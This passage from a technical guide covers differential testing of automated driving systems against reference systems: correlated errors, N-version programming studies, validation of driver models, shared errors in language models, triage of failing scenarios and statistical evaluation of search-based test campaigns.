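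The pattern changes if the system is more accurate than the reference. With error rates of 1% for the system and 2% for the reference, raising c from its value under independence to 0.8% reduces the share of discrepancies caused by system failures from 33% to 14%, and the share of system failures exposed from 98% to 20%. Good systems are therefore hard to test against poor references that share their mistakes.

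With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, so comparing them reveals some of the inputs on which both fail. In closed-loop driving, testers can at least save the scenarios in which both cars crash and check them later against a better reference.

### How a search selects the reference's errors

The formulas describe random samples, but a search keeps only the highest scores. An unsigned difference is high whenever either the tested system or the reference does very badly, so the search tends to find the errors of whichever one makes the more severe errors, even if it makes fewer.

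Suppose that out of 10,000 random scenarios, only the system fails in 200 and only the reference fails in 100. Suppose also that the system falls short by 1 metre on average and the reference by 3 metres, that both shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, and that the score equals the shortfall.

| Score above | System's failures | Reference's failures | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 200 | 100 | 67% |
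| 2 m | 27 | 51 | 35% |
| 4 m | 3.7 | 26 | 12% |
| 6 m | 0.5 | 14 | 4% |

In a random sample, the system would be at fault in two out of three discrepancies, but in almost all of the highest-scoring scenarios from a search, the reference is wrong. Breeding makes this worse because the next generation consists of variations on those scenarios.

A signed score removes cases in which only the reference crashes. It can't remove cases in which the reference avoids a crash only because it is wrong, and the witness score steers the search towards them. Suppose the braking example also varies the road surface, and on ice no car can brake harder than 2 m/s². The tester forgets to apply this limit to the driver model, which still brakes at 7.6 m/s² and needs only 18.08 metres to stop. The system is subject to the limit and needs 40 metres. The witness score now peaks on ice at a gap of 29.04 metres,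 with a value of 10.96, while the best score on a dry road is 2.63. But a driver with the same reaction time and the correct braking limit would need 36.5 metres on ice, so the collision at the peak is unavoidable.

If 1% of random scenarios include ice, a random test would seldom encounter this error, but the search would lead to it almost every time. A tester therefore has to estimate the reference's error rate from a sample of the search results, not from ordinary driving.

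### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Since the 1980s, software engineers have studied how large c is in practice, because it also matters for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently and the computer runs all versions and follows the majority. Some advocates also proposed using two versions as pseudo-oracles for each other.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program,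 which earlier researchers had run on several million test cases.

Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate across all versions was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 that the model of independent failures predicts. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The experiment used the 28th program as the reference. If that program alone had been wrong, all 27 versions would have appeared to fail together, which never happened. A fault common to all 28 would have gone unnoticed, but, as Knight and Leveson argue, such a fault would only strengthen their conclusion.

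Their counts for pairs of versions show what a tester would have seen. Version 8 failed 323 times. The table gives the results of the formulas above with version 8 as the system under test, assuming the tester compares only whether each version passes or fails.

| Reference | Its failures | Common failures | Version 8's failures exposed | Version 8 at fault among discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
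| Version 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Version 12 | 427 | 1 | 99.7% | 43% |
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0% | 0% |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 89% | 3% |

Version 20 was right on more than 99.9% of inputs and came from the other university, yet it failed on every input that version 8 failed on. Version 22 was the least reliable of all 27 and would have exposed most of version 8's failures, but it would also have raised 9,620 false alarms. A reference's error rate is therefore a poor guide to which failures it will expose. Comparing full outputs might expose more failures than the table suggests, because each version computed 241 values, and two versions that failed on the same input may have got different values wrong.

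The programmers had not copied from one another. Several forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. That alone is enough to cause common failures. If 5% of images are hard, and the system fails on 40% of these and the reference on 20%, independently of each other, then p_S is 2% and p_R is 1%, as before. But c is 0.4%, twenty times what independence across all images would give. A search for failures moves towards the hard inputs, where common failures are most frequent.

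### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Avizienis and his former students, objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked without a rigorous development process and that other experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the experiment most often cited against them had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures coincided. They had found that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on a NASA project with 20 programs. That project used a method close to the one their critics favoured and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

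Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a majority vote gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce a majority has also failed, because it no longer does its job. That is a good answer for a flight computer, but the objection matters more for testing than it did in the original dispute. Two programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree, and the disagreement leads the tester to the fault. The counts of common failures therefore overstate what a tester who compares outputs would miss, by an amount the experiment didn't measure.

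Using multiple versions still reduced failures. Groups of three failed at an average rate of 0.004%, about 17 times less often than single versions, but the individual rates would predict an improvement of more than 600 times if failures were independent. Years later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as debatable, and Lyu had been one of the critics. The disagreement is about how large c is, and c probably has no single value, since it depends on the problem and the pair of programs.

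### The Regulation 157 models in real near-crashes

The two driver models in Regulation 157 are obvious candidates for a witness, and there is direct evidence of how they go wrong. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) ran both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle had cut in sharply and the driver had braked in time. The team rebuilt the movements of both vehicles from video, replaced the driver's braking with constant speed, and let each model take over once its criterion for braking was met. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

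| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the human | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 behaves like the slow reference in the braking example. In 3 of the 24 events in which braking mattered, or 13% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 32%), it crashed although an ordinary driver had not. A tester who relied on it would have called those collisions unpreventable. All three involved a fast lane change. Model 1 detects a lane change only from the other vehicle's position, and its delay is the same however fast that vehicle is moving sideways.

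Model 2 has the opposite problem. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one event it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. It would be a poor norm, because a system that braked exactly when these drivers did would count as late in 28 of 38 events. It is harder to judge as a witness that a collision was avoidable. Olleja and colleagues describe a vehicle that drifts slightly within its lane and a second or two later swerves across. Model 2 may slow down at the drift, which a careful driver would ignore, and so avoid a collision that the driver could not. Its braking is physically possible, but a system that braked for every such drift would be a nuisance in traffic.

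The data can't show how often this happens. The human drivers avoided a collision in every event in the sample, so no model could do better than they did, and the study could only detect models that did worse. Olleja and colleagues say that validation should also include crashes. The sample also leaves out drivers who were distracted or who steered out of danger, and two thirds of the drivers it includes were under 35.

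In his doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) repeats the conclusion that neither model performs like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent. He adds that it is problematic to base the safety targets of driver assistance systems only on observed human behaviour.

### Shared errors in language models

One might expect learned models to share fewer errors if different companies train them. Pei and colleagues made a similar assumption when they took the majority label from a set of image classifiers as correct. The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models, which have no connection with driving, but the results are relevant to this assumption.

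*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard run by HuggingFace, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

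Models that err independently can still choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared a mistake. But when two models do give the same wrong answer, a tester who only compares them misses the failure, whatever its cause.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But on Helm, the models' accuracy mattered more than their company. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A different supplier is therefore weak evidence that a reference makes different errors. A tester who switches to a more accurate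 reference should expect it to make fewer errors, but to share a larger proportion of them with the system under test.

Kim and colleagues also studied using one model to mark another's answers, which makes the marking model a norm. Such judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. The formulas above explain both effects. For yes-or-no answers, the system's measured error rate is the rate of discrepancies, p_S + p_R − 2c, which exceeds its true error rate by p_R − 2c. If more than half of the reference's errors are common failures, this difference is negative and the system looks better than it is. If the system makes no errors, c is zero and its measured error rate is p_R, the reference's own error rate.

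### References written by a language model

Language models have also made references easier to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, describes renewed interest in writing multiple versions of a program, because writing another version no longer takes as much work as writing the first. The references may then all come from the same language model, which can make mistakes.

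Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Nuances are the Key*, built a test method on such references and called it *differential prompting*. Given a program that may contain a bug, it works as follows:

1. ChatGPT describes what the program is supposed to do.
2. From this description alone, ChatGPT writes two new programs, which serve as references.
3. ChatGPT proposes varied test inputs for the original program.
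4. Both references run on an input. If their outputs differ, the method discards the input.
5. If the references agree and the original program gives a different output, the method reports a failure. Otherwise it tries another input, up to ten times.

The description in step 1 keeps the original bug out of most of the references. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly for a corrected version of a buggy program, only 6.8% of the results were correct. But ChatGPT correctly described the purpose of 91% of buggy programs, and 74.6% of the references written from its descriptions were free of the original bug.

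On QuixBugs, a collection of short faulty programs, the method found a correct failing test for 75% of the buggy programs, compared with 28.8% for prompting ChatGPT directly. It raised a false alarm on 5% of the correct programs, while direct prompting raised one on all of them. The references were therefore good enough to guide the tests, even though a quarter of them contained the same bug as the program being tested. All the programs had fewer than 100 lines, and Li and colleagues checked the method on only a handful of newer programs that could not have been in ChatGPT's training data.

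The two references are not independent, because ChatGPT writes both from the same description. If they were independent, both would contain the original bug in 6.5% of cases. When ChatGPT gets a program's purpose wrong, both references implement the same wrong purpose and agree with each other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when both references have the same bug.

They also distinguish a true failure from a coincidental one. Suppose a program returns 12 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 20, when the correct answer is 4. If both references return 2, the comparison correctly reports a failure, but the expected output is wrong, and a test based on it will reject a correct repair. The discrepancy still helps find the bug, even though the references are not a valid standard for the correct output.

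### Checking the reference independently

The most useful precaution with a witness is to check that each of its runs was attainable and safe. A short program can read the log and confirm that the reference braked within the limit for that road, did not react before the danger was visible, and did not touch anything with its car. In the example with ice, the check would reject the run because the reference braked at 7.6 m/s² where only 2 was possible. The check needs no extra simulations, but someone has to set the limits, and a wrong limit brings back the original problem.

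The attainability check should run during the search, because otherwise the search may use its whole budget on scenarios with icy roads. A tester can treat attainability as a constraint and rank every scenario with an unattainable run below all the others.

A norm needs much more, because it has to behave correctly as well as safely. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) proposes a procedure for validating models that predict what other drivers will do, and it also suits driver models used as references. The tester selects comparable situations from recordings of real traffic and checks whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as the human, such as following or changing lane. The tester compares how the two carry out the manoeuvre only if they chose the same one. A single distance measure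 can mislead, because a model that drives into the next car may be only a short distance from the path the human took. The paper tested a copy of a model from an earlier automated driving study, and the copy chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 40% of its predictions.

This takes considerable work. Olleja and colleagues' study began with 685 recorded events, of which the researchers reviewed 209 and kept 51. After marking the other vehicle's position in the video by hand, they could reconstruct 38 events, all of one type of situation.

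### Adding dissimilar references

Another reference helps only if it fails on different scenarios. In Knight and Leveson's data, using version 12 as a reference alongside version 20 would have exposed 322 of version 8's 323 failures. How the tester combines the references matters just as much.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates this with a legal test for language models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody can tell which one without already knowing the answer.

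A simulator shows which car did not crash, so a tester who uses several references as witnesses can take the highest of their safety margins instead of taking a vote. However, this rule always favours the most capable reference. If one of the three references in the braking example needs only 8.56 metres, it determines every result. The tester therefore has to check that each reference's performance is attainable before taking the maximum.

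To save simulations, the tester can run the other references only when the system and the main reference both crash, because those are the only cases where they can supply a missing witness. Unless another reference already exists, setting one up usually takes more effort than running it. The blog of Regehr, a compiler researcher, gives the example of C compilers, which have dozens of independent implementations. There are far fewer driving systems to choose from.

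### Setting some scenarios aside

Differential prompting discards inputs on which its references disagree. A tester of driving systems can similarly withhold a verdict where nobody has validated the reference. The Regulation 157 models cover only three motorway situations, and the near-crash results suggest that model 1 also shouldn't be used for cut-ins with a fast sideways movement.

Abstaining when references disagree misses the errors they share, as any comparison does. Suppose two references are each wrong on 1% of 100,000 inputs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 1,980 inputs and are both wrong on 10. If they are instead both wrong on 800, they disagree on only 400. The tester then abstains less often and may take this as a good sign, even though the verdicts the references agree on are much less trustworthy.

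Abstention also affects where a search goes. If an excluded scenario gets a low score, the population leaves that region, and failures there remain undiscovered. The tester can instead keep a separate list of excluded scenarios, ranked by the system's own margin, and examine the most dangerous by hand or with another reference. This requires more manual work, some of it on unavoidable collisions.

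### Repairing the reference during the campaign

When an inspection shows that the reference was wrong, the obvious response is to correct it. For model 1, Olleja's thesis suggests using the other vehicle's sideways speed as well as its position to decide when a lane change has begun.

Repairing the reference changes the fitness function, so earlier scores are no longer comparable with new ones. The tester has to run the repaired reference on every scenario still in the population or the archive. At one minute each, 500 scenarios take a little over eight hours. The system's runs remain valid unless the system and the reference shared a simulation. If the tester saves each version of the reference with its results, they can later see which discrepancies depended on a repair.

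Repairs have a less obvious limit, because people inspect only discrepancies and so don't find the errors that the reference shares with the system. Take the example in which the system is wrong on 2% of images, the reference on 1%, and both on 0.8%. If the tester corrects every case in which only the reference was wrong, the reference's error rate falls to 0.8%, and every remaining discrepancy is a system error. But the reference's remaining errors are all shared with the system, so the comparison still misses 40% of the system's failures.

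To find common failures, the tester has to inspect cases in which the two agree. In this example, 800 of the 98,800 agreements that remain after the repair are common failures, so a tester would have to check about 370 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one common failure.

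## Checking, sorting and reporting the cases found

When the search stops, the tester has a list of scenarios ranked by fitness. Some reveal faults in the system under test. Others result from errors in the reference, faults in the simulator or chance, and these can score higher than any scenario that reveals a genuine fault, so the tester has to check each case before counting it as a fault in the system.

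### The order of work

1. *Re-run the case.* Run both systems several times and leave the original run out of the result.
2. *Confirm the violation without the reference.* Use the simulator's true positions to see whether the car touched anything, and check that its motion fits its brake commands.
3. *Assign an outcome.* Check that the reference's run was attainable, then decide whether both systems were safe, only the system failed, only the reference failed, or both failed.
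4. *Shrink the case.* Remove every parameter that the failure doesn't need.
5. *Group duplicates.* Put cases with the same cause together. This is easier after shrinking, because irrelevant details no longer make them look different.

Including the original run would bias the result because the search kept the case for its high score, which may have been luck. Suppose a test exceeds the reporting threshold in 30% of runs. If the tester takes the median of the original run and two repeats, as in CoCoMagic, only one repeat has to exceed the threshold, and the chance of that is 51%. With three new runs, two have to exceed it, and the chance falls to 22%. The repeats by Yousefizadeh and colleagues removed about one apparent difference in eight, and three new runs would probably have removed more.

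A collision that occurs in only some of the repeats is still a failure. The tester should record how often it happens with each system, for example in 6 of 20 runs with the system under test and in none of 20 with the reference.

### Five cases from one campaign

In this invented campaign, the system under test is a new release of an emergency braking system, and the reference is the previous release. Both slow the car at 8 m/s², but the new release reacts after 0.8 seconds and the previous one after 0.5 seconds. In each case, a stationary van comes into view ahead. The margin is again the available distance minus the stopping distance, so it is negative if the car hits the van.

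| Case | Speed (m/s) | Distance to van (m) | h_S (m) | h_R (m) | Witness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 38 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 52 | −3.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | −17 | 19 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | −4 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 14 | 40 | −12.25 | −12.25 | −12.25 |

Case 3 has by far the highest score, but it is a reference error. The van stands behind the crest of a hill and comes into view only 24 metres away. Even with no reaction delay, the brakes need 25 metres to stop the car from this speed, so no emergency brake could have prevented the collision by responding to the van. The old release stopped in time only because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle and, according to the log, began to brake a second before the van was visible. The tester therefore withdraws the witness.

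Case 4 is a simulator fault. The new release needs 41 metres to stop and had 45, so it should not have crashed. The log shows full braking, but no deceleration over the last 8 metres. Two pieces of the road map don't quite meet at that point, and the simulated car lost contact with the ground. The old release stopped 2 metres before the gap. Repeating the runs doesn't expose this fault, because the gap is always there, but the collision disappears when the tester moves the whole scenario 50 metres along the road.

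Case 1 is a genuine failure. It originally included light fog, dusk, two parked cars and a cyclist. The tester removes these four details one at a time and runs both systems five times after each change, which takes 40 simulations. The outcome stays the same, so only speed and distance matter. At 20 m/s, only the new release crashes when the van appears between 35 and 41 metres ahead. After each change, the tester should also check when each system starts to brake, because the cause of a collision can change even if the collision still happens. For example, removing the parked cars might make the new release fail to detect the van.

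Case 2 shrinks to the same description, with a range of 48 to 55.2 metres at 24 m/s. In both cases the limits are the stopping distances for reaction times of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, so the cases are duplicates and the slower reaction causes both.

Case 5 comes from a separate list of scenarios in which both releases crashed. Neither braked, because the sun was low behind the van. A car at this speed needs 12.25 metres to stop once it brakes, so any system that reacted within 1.98 seconds would have avoided the collision. This calculation reveals a fault that both releases share, which comparing their behaviour would miss.

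The five cases therefore contain two faults in the new release, of which the update introduced one.

### Counting distinct failures

Researchers can't shrink and diagnose thousands of cases by hand, so they usually use software to identify the distinct ones. *scenoRITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) grouped similar violations automatically by their features. It found 1,146 unique violations in Apollo, while two earlier tools, AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, found 7 and 37. The gap is hard to interpret because scenoRITA also checks for speeding, unsafe lane changes, hard braking and fast acceleration, which the other two don't. It also generated about five to eight times as many scenarios in the same time.

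A simpler method counts a case only if it lies at least a set distance from every case already counted. The total can depend on the order in which cases are checked. Suppose three failures lie at 0, 1.5 and 3 on a scale, and the required distance is 2. A tester who starts with the failure at 0 also counts the one at 3, for a total of two, but a tester who starts with the failure at 1.5 counts only that one.

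The threshold matters even more. In the CoCoMagic experiments, raising the required distance from 1.0 to 1.6 increased the share of tests removed from about 10% to about 30%. Yousefizadeh and colleagues reported results for a range of thresholds rather than just one, so readers can see at which thresholds CoCoMagic loses its lead.

A *feature map* divides the possible failures into cells and counts how many cells a tool reaches. Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe how one was used at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing. Six tools generated roads to make two lane-keeping systems leave their lane. The map had four features:

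- how many directions the road covers;
- its sharpest curvature;
- how much the steering angle varies;
- how close the car drives to the edge of the lane.

The organisers measured these features over the 30 metres before and after each failure and divided each into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. A run's score is the number of cells it reaches divided by the number that all tools together reached across all their runs on the same system. The final score is the sum of a tool's average scores on the two systems, so the maximum is 2.

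| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

Even the winner's three-hour runs reached on average only about 11% of the cells that the tools reached together, so one run gives a very incomplete picture of a system's failures. The score also depends on which tools take part, so scores from different years are not comparable. A run that reaches 20 of 100 known cells scores 0.20, but the same run scores 0.10 if a new tool reaches another 100 cells.

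The two columns of failures aren't comparable either. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and was counted as failing only when 85% of the car was outside the lane, while DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and was counted as failing at 10%. The borders between cells are also arbitrary, so almost identical failures can fall into different cells, and faults with different causes can fall into the same one.

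The competition has since moved away from this task. In the 2025 contest, described by Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, tools selected tests for self-driving cars from an existing set. The 2026 contest for generating new tests concerns drones. According to ICST, the software testing conference that shares this contest with SBFT, tools place and resize obstacles to make a drone crash or leave its path.

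The latest SBFT contest for self-driving cars, which Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues (2026) describe in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, asked tools to put existing tests in an order that reveals failures early. It used no feature map. With n tests, of which m fail at positions TF₁ to TF_m, the score is

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_m)/(n · m) + 1/(2n)

The only competitor, ITEP4SDC, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.50 for random order. But that average covers only the 5,941 test suites (14%) for which it produced an order. It failed on the other 35,659, so it is not yet a replacement for random order.

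APFD also treats every failing test as a separate fault. Suppose five of ten tests fail, four of them from the same cause. An order that puts those four first and the different failure tenth scores 0.65. An order that puts the different failure first, one of the four second and the other three at the end scores only 0.45, although it reveals both causes after two tests.

### Extracting rules from the cases

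Rules can describe the conditions under which two systems differ, which saves engineers from watching hundreds of recordings. Yousefizadeh and colleagues used RuleFit, an algorithm that works in three steps:

1. It trains many decision trees to predict how much the two versions differ in a scenario.
2. It turns each path through a tree into a yes-or-no rule, such as "the car is slow and a pedestrian on the left is very close".
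3. It fits a linear formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each rule that applies. A penalty on these amounts pushes most of them to zero and so removes the less useful rules.

In an invented example, the formula starts at 0.4, adds 1.2 if the rule about the pedestrian applies and subtracts 0.7 if it is very dark. For a slow car near a pedestrian in the dark, it predicts a difference of 0.9, where a positive value means the new version does worse.

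The team applied RuleFit to 2,573 cases, of which 1,967 showed a difference and 606 did not. They trained it on 80% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 500 times with different random seeds. They also compared it with two methods that combine many trees without simplifying them.

| Method | Average error | Rules or tree paths | Conditions in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.71 | 29 | 2.1 |
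| Random forest | 0.68 | 1,010 | 3.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.67 | 2,010 | 4.1 |

RuleFit loses little accuracy and produces a list of rules that a person can read. However, its error of 0.71 is large compared with the average difference of 1.55 in CoCoMagic's tests, so the rules are only a rough guide. Every case with a difference matched at least one rule, but this is weak evidence for the rules because a single very broad rule could match every case. A tester should also check how many cases without a difference match the same rules.

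Four industry experts with two to nine years of experience then rated the ten most important rules, which the team had rewritten in plain language. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.0 for ease of understanding and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. Of the 40 usefulness ratings, 30 were 4 or 5 and none were 1 or 2. The experts had no other rules to compare these with, such as rules written by an engineer, and the study did not measure whether the rules helped them find faults. Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe the rules as starting points for investigation.

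The tester should remove reference errors and simulator faults before extracting rules, because the rules depend on the quality of the cases. If many cases resemble case 4, for example, the strongest rule may describe the gap in the road map.

### Testing whether the fitness helped

Random scenarios may fail as often as those the search finds, so a long list of failures doesn't show that the fitness function guided the search. The fairest way to compare search methods is to give each the same number of simulations. A search that compares two systems needs two simulations per scenario, while a search on the system under test alone needs one, plus a run of the reference system for each collision it finds. The numbers below are invented and assume a budget of 1,000 simulations.

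| Method | System runs | Reference runs | Collisions | Distinct avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with both systems | 500 | 500 | 90 | 24 |
| Search with the system alone | 800 | 200 | 200 | 15 |
| Random scenarios | 950 | 50 | 50 | 6 |

The search with the system alone finds the most collisions, but many are unavoidable or duplicates. If the tester had instead allowed each method 500 scenarios, the search with both systems would have used far more simulations than the other two methods, and the comparison would have favoured it.

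CoCoMagic's evaluation doesn't show whether comparing versions finds more new faults than searching the new version alone, because random search and the standard genetic algorithm also ran both versions. The experiments do show why testers should report time as well as the number of simulations. The two competing methods produced more invalid scenarios than CoCoMagic, for example with overlapping objects. These didn't count towards the limit of 500, but starting them still took time.

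Two further checks need little or no extra work:

- *Compare parents with their children.* If high-scoring scenarios don't produce better children than low-scoring ones, selection isn't helping.
- *Replace the fitness with random numbers.* If the same algorithm then finds as many failures, its success comes from something else, such as good starting scenarios.

### Repeating the search

Evolutionary search depends on chance, so the tester has to repeat the whole search with different random seeds. Arcuri and Briand's guidance on evaluating randomised algorithms recommends reporting an *effect size*, which measures how large a difference is, alongside a test of statistical significance. One they recommend is the Vargha–Delaney statistic, the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B, with ties counting as half:

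Â = (pairs that A wins + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose five runs of a differential search find 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 distinct failures, and five runs of random search find 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Of the 25 possible pairs, the differential search finds more failures in 19 and the same number in 2. Each tie counts as half, so Â is 20/25, or 0.80. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

An Â of 0.80 is a large effect, but the Mann–Whitney test, a standard significance test for such data, gives a p-value of about 0.15. Five runs are too few to rule out chance. With thousands of runs, a difference too small to matter can become statistically significant.

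The tester should treat a whole search as one observation, not each test it finds. Tests from the same search often descend from the same parents, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred separate searches. CoCoMagic's evaluation ran each method ten times and reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for its advantage in fitness over the standard algorithm. With ten values per method, a Mann–Whitney test can't give an exact p-value below about 10⁻⁵, even if all of one method's values are higher than the other's. The reported p-value must therefore come from more than one such comparison, for example from comparing individual tests or combining several p-values, and may overstate the certainty.

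### Planting known faults

To estimate how many failures the campaign missed, the tester can plant known faults in the system, one at a time, and see how many the campaign finds. Examples are a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds or a detector that ignores pedestrians coming from the left. Bugs that engineers have already fixed are often better choices, because invented faults tend to be easier to find.

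The tester then removes these faults and plants others in the reference. In an invented campaign, the results might be:

| Faults planted in | Planted | Surfaced | Attributed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| System under test | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Reference | 20 | 9 | 6 |

The campaign found 80% of the system's 20 faults, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The second row shows that triage can fail, since three faults in the reference were reported as faults in the system.

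A low number in the second row isn't always good. If the fitness is the witness score, the search seldom finds faults that make the reference crash, and these faults hide failures of the system. To measure this effect, the tester can leave a fault in the reference and repeat the search for the system's 20 faults. If the campaign now finds 9 instead of 16, the faulty reference has hidden 7. To measure how well the campaign finds failures common to the system and the reference, the tester can plant the same fault in both.

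Testing 40 faults with 500 scenarios each and two one-minute runs per scenario takes about 28 days on one machine, or just under three on ten. The tester can shorten the searches, but the results then apply only to the shorter searches, not to the full campaign.

### Realism and failure rates on the road

A failure matters more if the scenario could happen in traffic. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared collisions from DeepScenario, a public set of simulated scenarios for Apollo, with reports of real collisions involving autonomous vehicles in California. They compared weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. These attributes were distributed very differently in the two sets, but individual simulated collisions were similar to real ones.

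These two results are compatible. If half of the simulated collisions happen in rain and only a few of the real ones do, the distributions differ, but each rainy simulated collision may still have a close real counterpart. A search can therefore produce plausible scenarios without matching how often each kind occurs in reality. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the sets are small and that the five attributes omit speed and distance. A cut-in that no driver would attempt could therefore still count as realistic.

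Because a search looks for failures, the share of scenarios that fail is not a failure rate on the road. If 60 of 500 scenarios end in a collision, the 12% reflects the parameter ranges and how well the search worked. A rate requires two numbers for each type of situation:

failures per km = Σ (encounters per km × probability of failure per encounter)

The campaign helps with the second number, but the first has to come from traffic recordings. In case 1, suppose that a stationary vehicle appears 35 to 41 metres ahead of a car at 20 m/s once in every 2 million kilometres, and the driver fails to brake in one of ten such encounters. The new release would then have one extra collision per 20 million kilometres from this situation. The sum over all known situations still leaves out the failures the search missed.

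The tester can estimate an overall rate by drawing scenarios at random from recorded traffic instead of searching. If 3,000 of these scenarios produce no collision, the tester can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 encounters, provided the simulator is accurate and the recordings are representative. A search doesn't estimate this rate, so a drop in the number of failures it finds doesn't show that a new release is safer.

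### A checklist for reading someone else's report

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What was the reference, and did it serve as a witness or a norm? | No limits on its braking, reaction time or information |
| What is the exact fitness formula? | An absolute difference in a report that claims to count new faults |
| How did the authors confirm each violation? | The only evidence is that the two systems differ |
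| How often did they repeat each case? | One run, or an average that includes the run that selected the case |
| How many cases had each of the four outcomes? | No figure for scenarios in which both systems failed |
| What makes two failures distinct? | A single threshold, or a count of raw collisions |
| Did every method get the same number of simulations? | Each comparison of two systems counts as one run |
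| Which tests or runs did the authors exclude? | Averages that cover only the successes |
| How often did they repeat the whole search? | Very small p-values from a few searches, and no effect size |
| Did they plant faults in both the system and the reference? | A claim of thoroughness based only on the number of failures found |
| Where do the parameter ranges come from? | A failure rate for the road without data on how often the situations occur |
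| Can someone else repeat the runs? | Missing software versions, maps, random seeds or logs |
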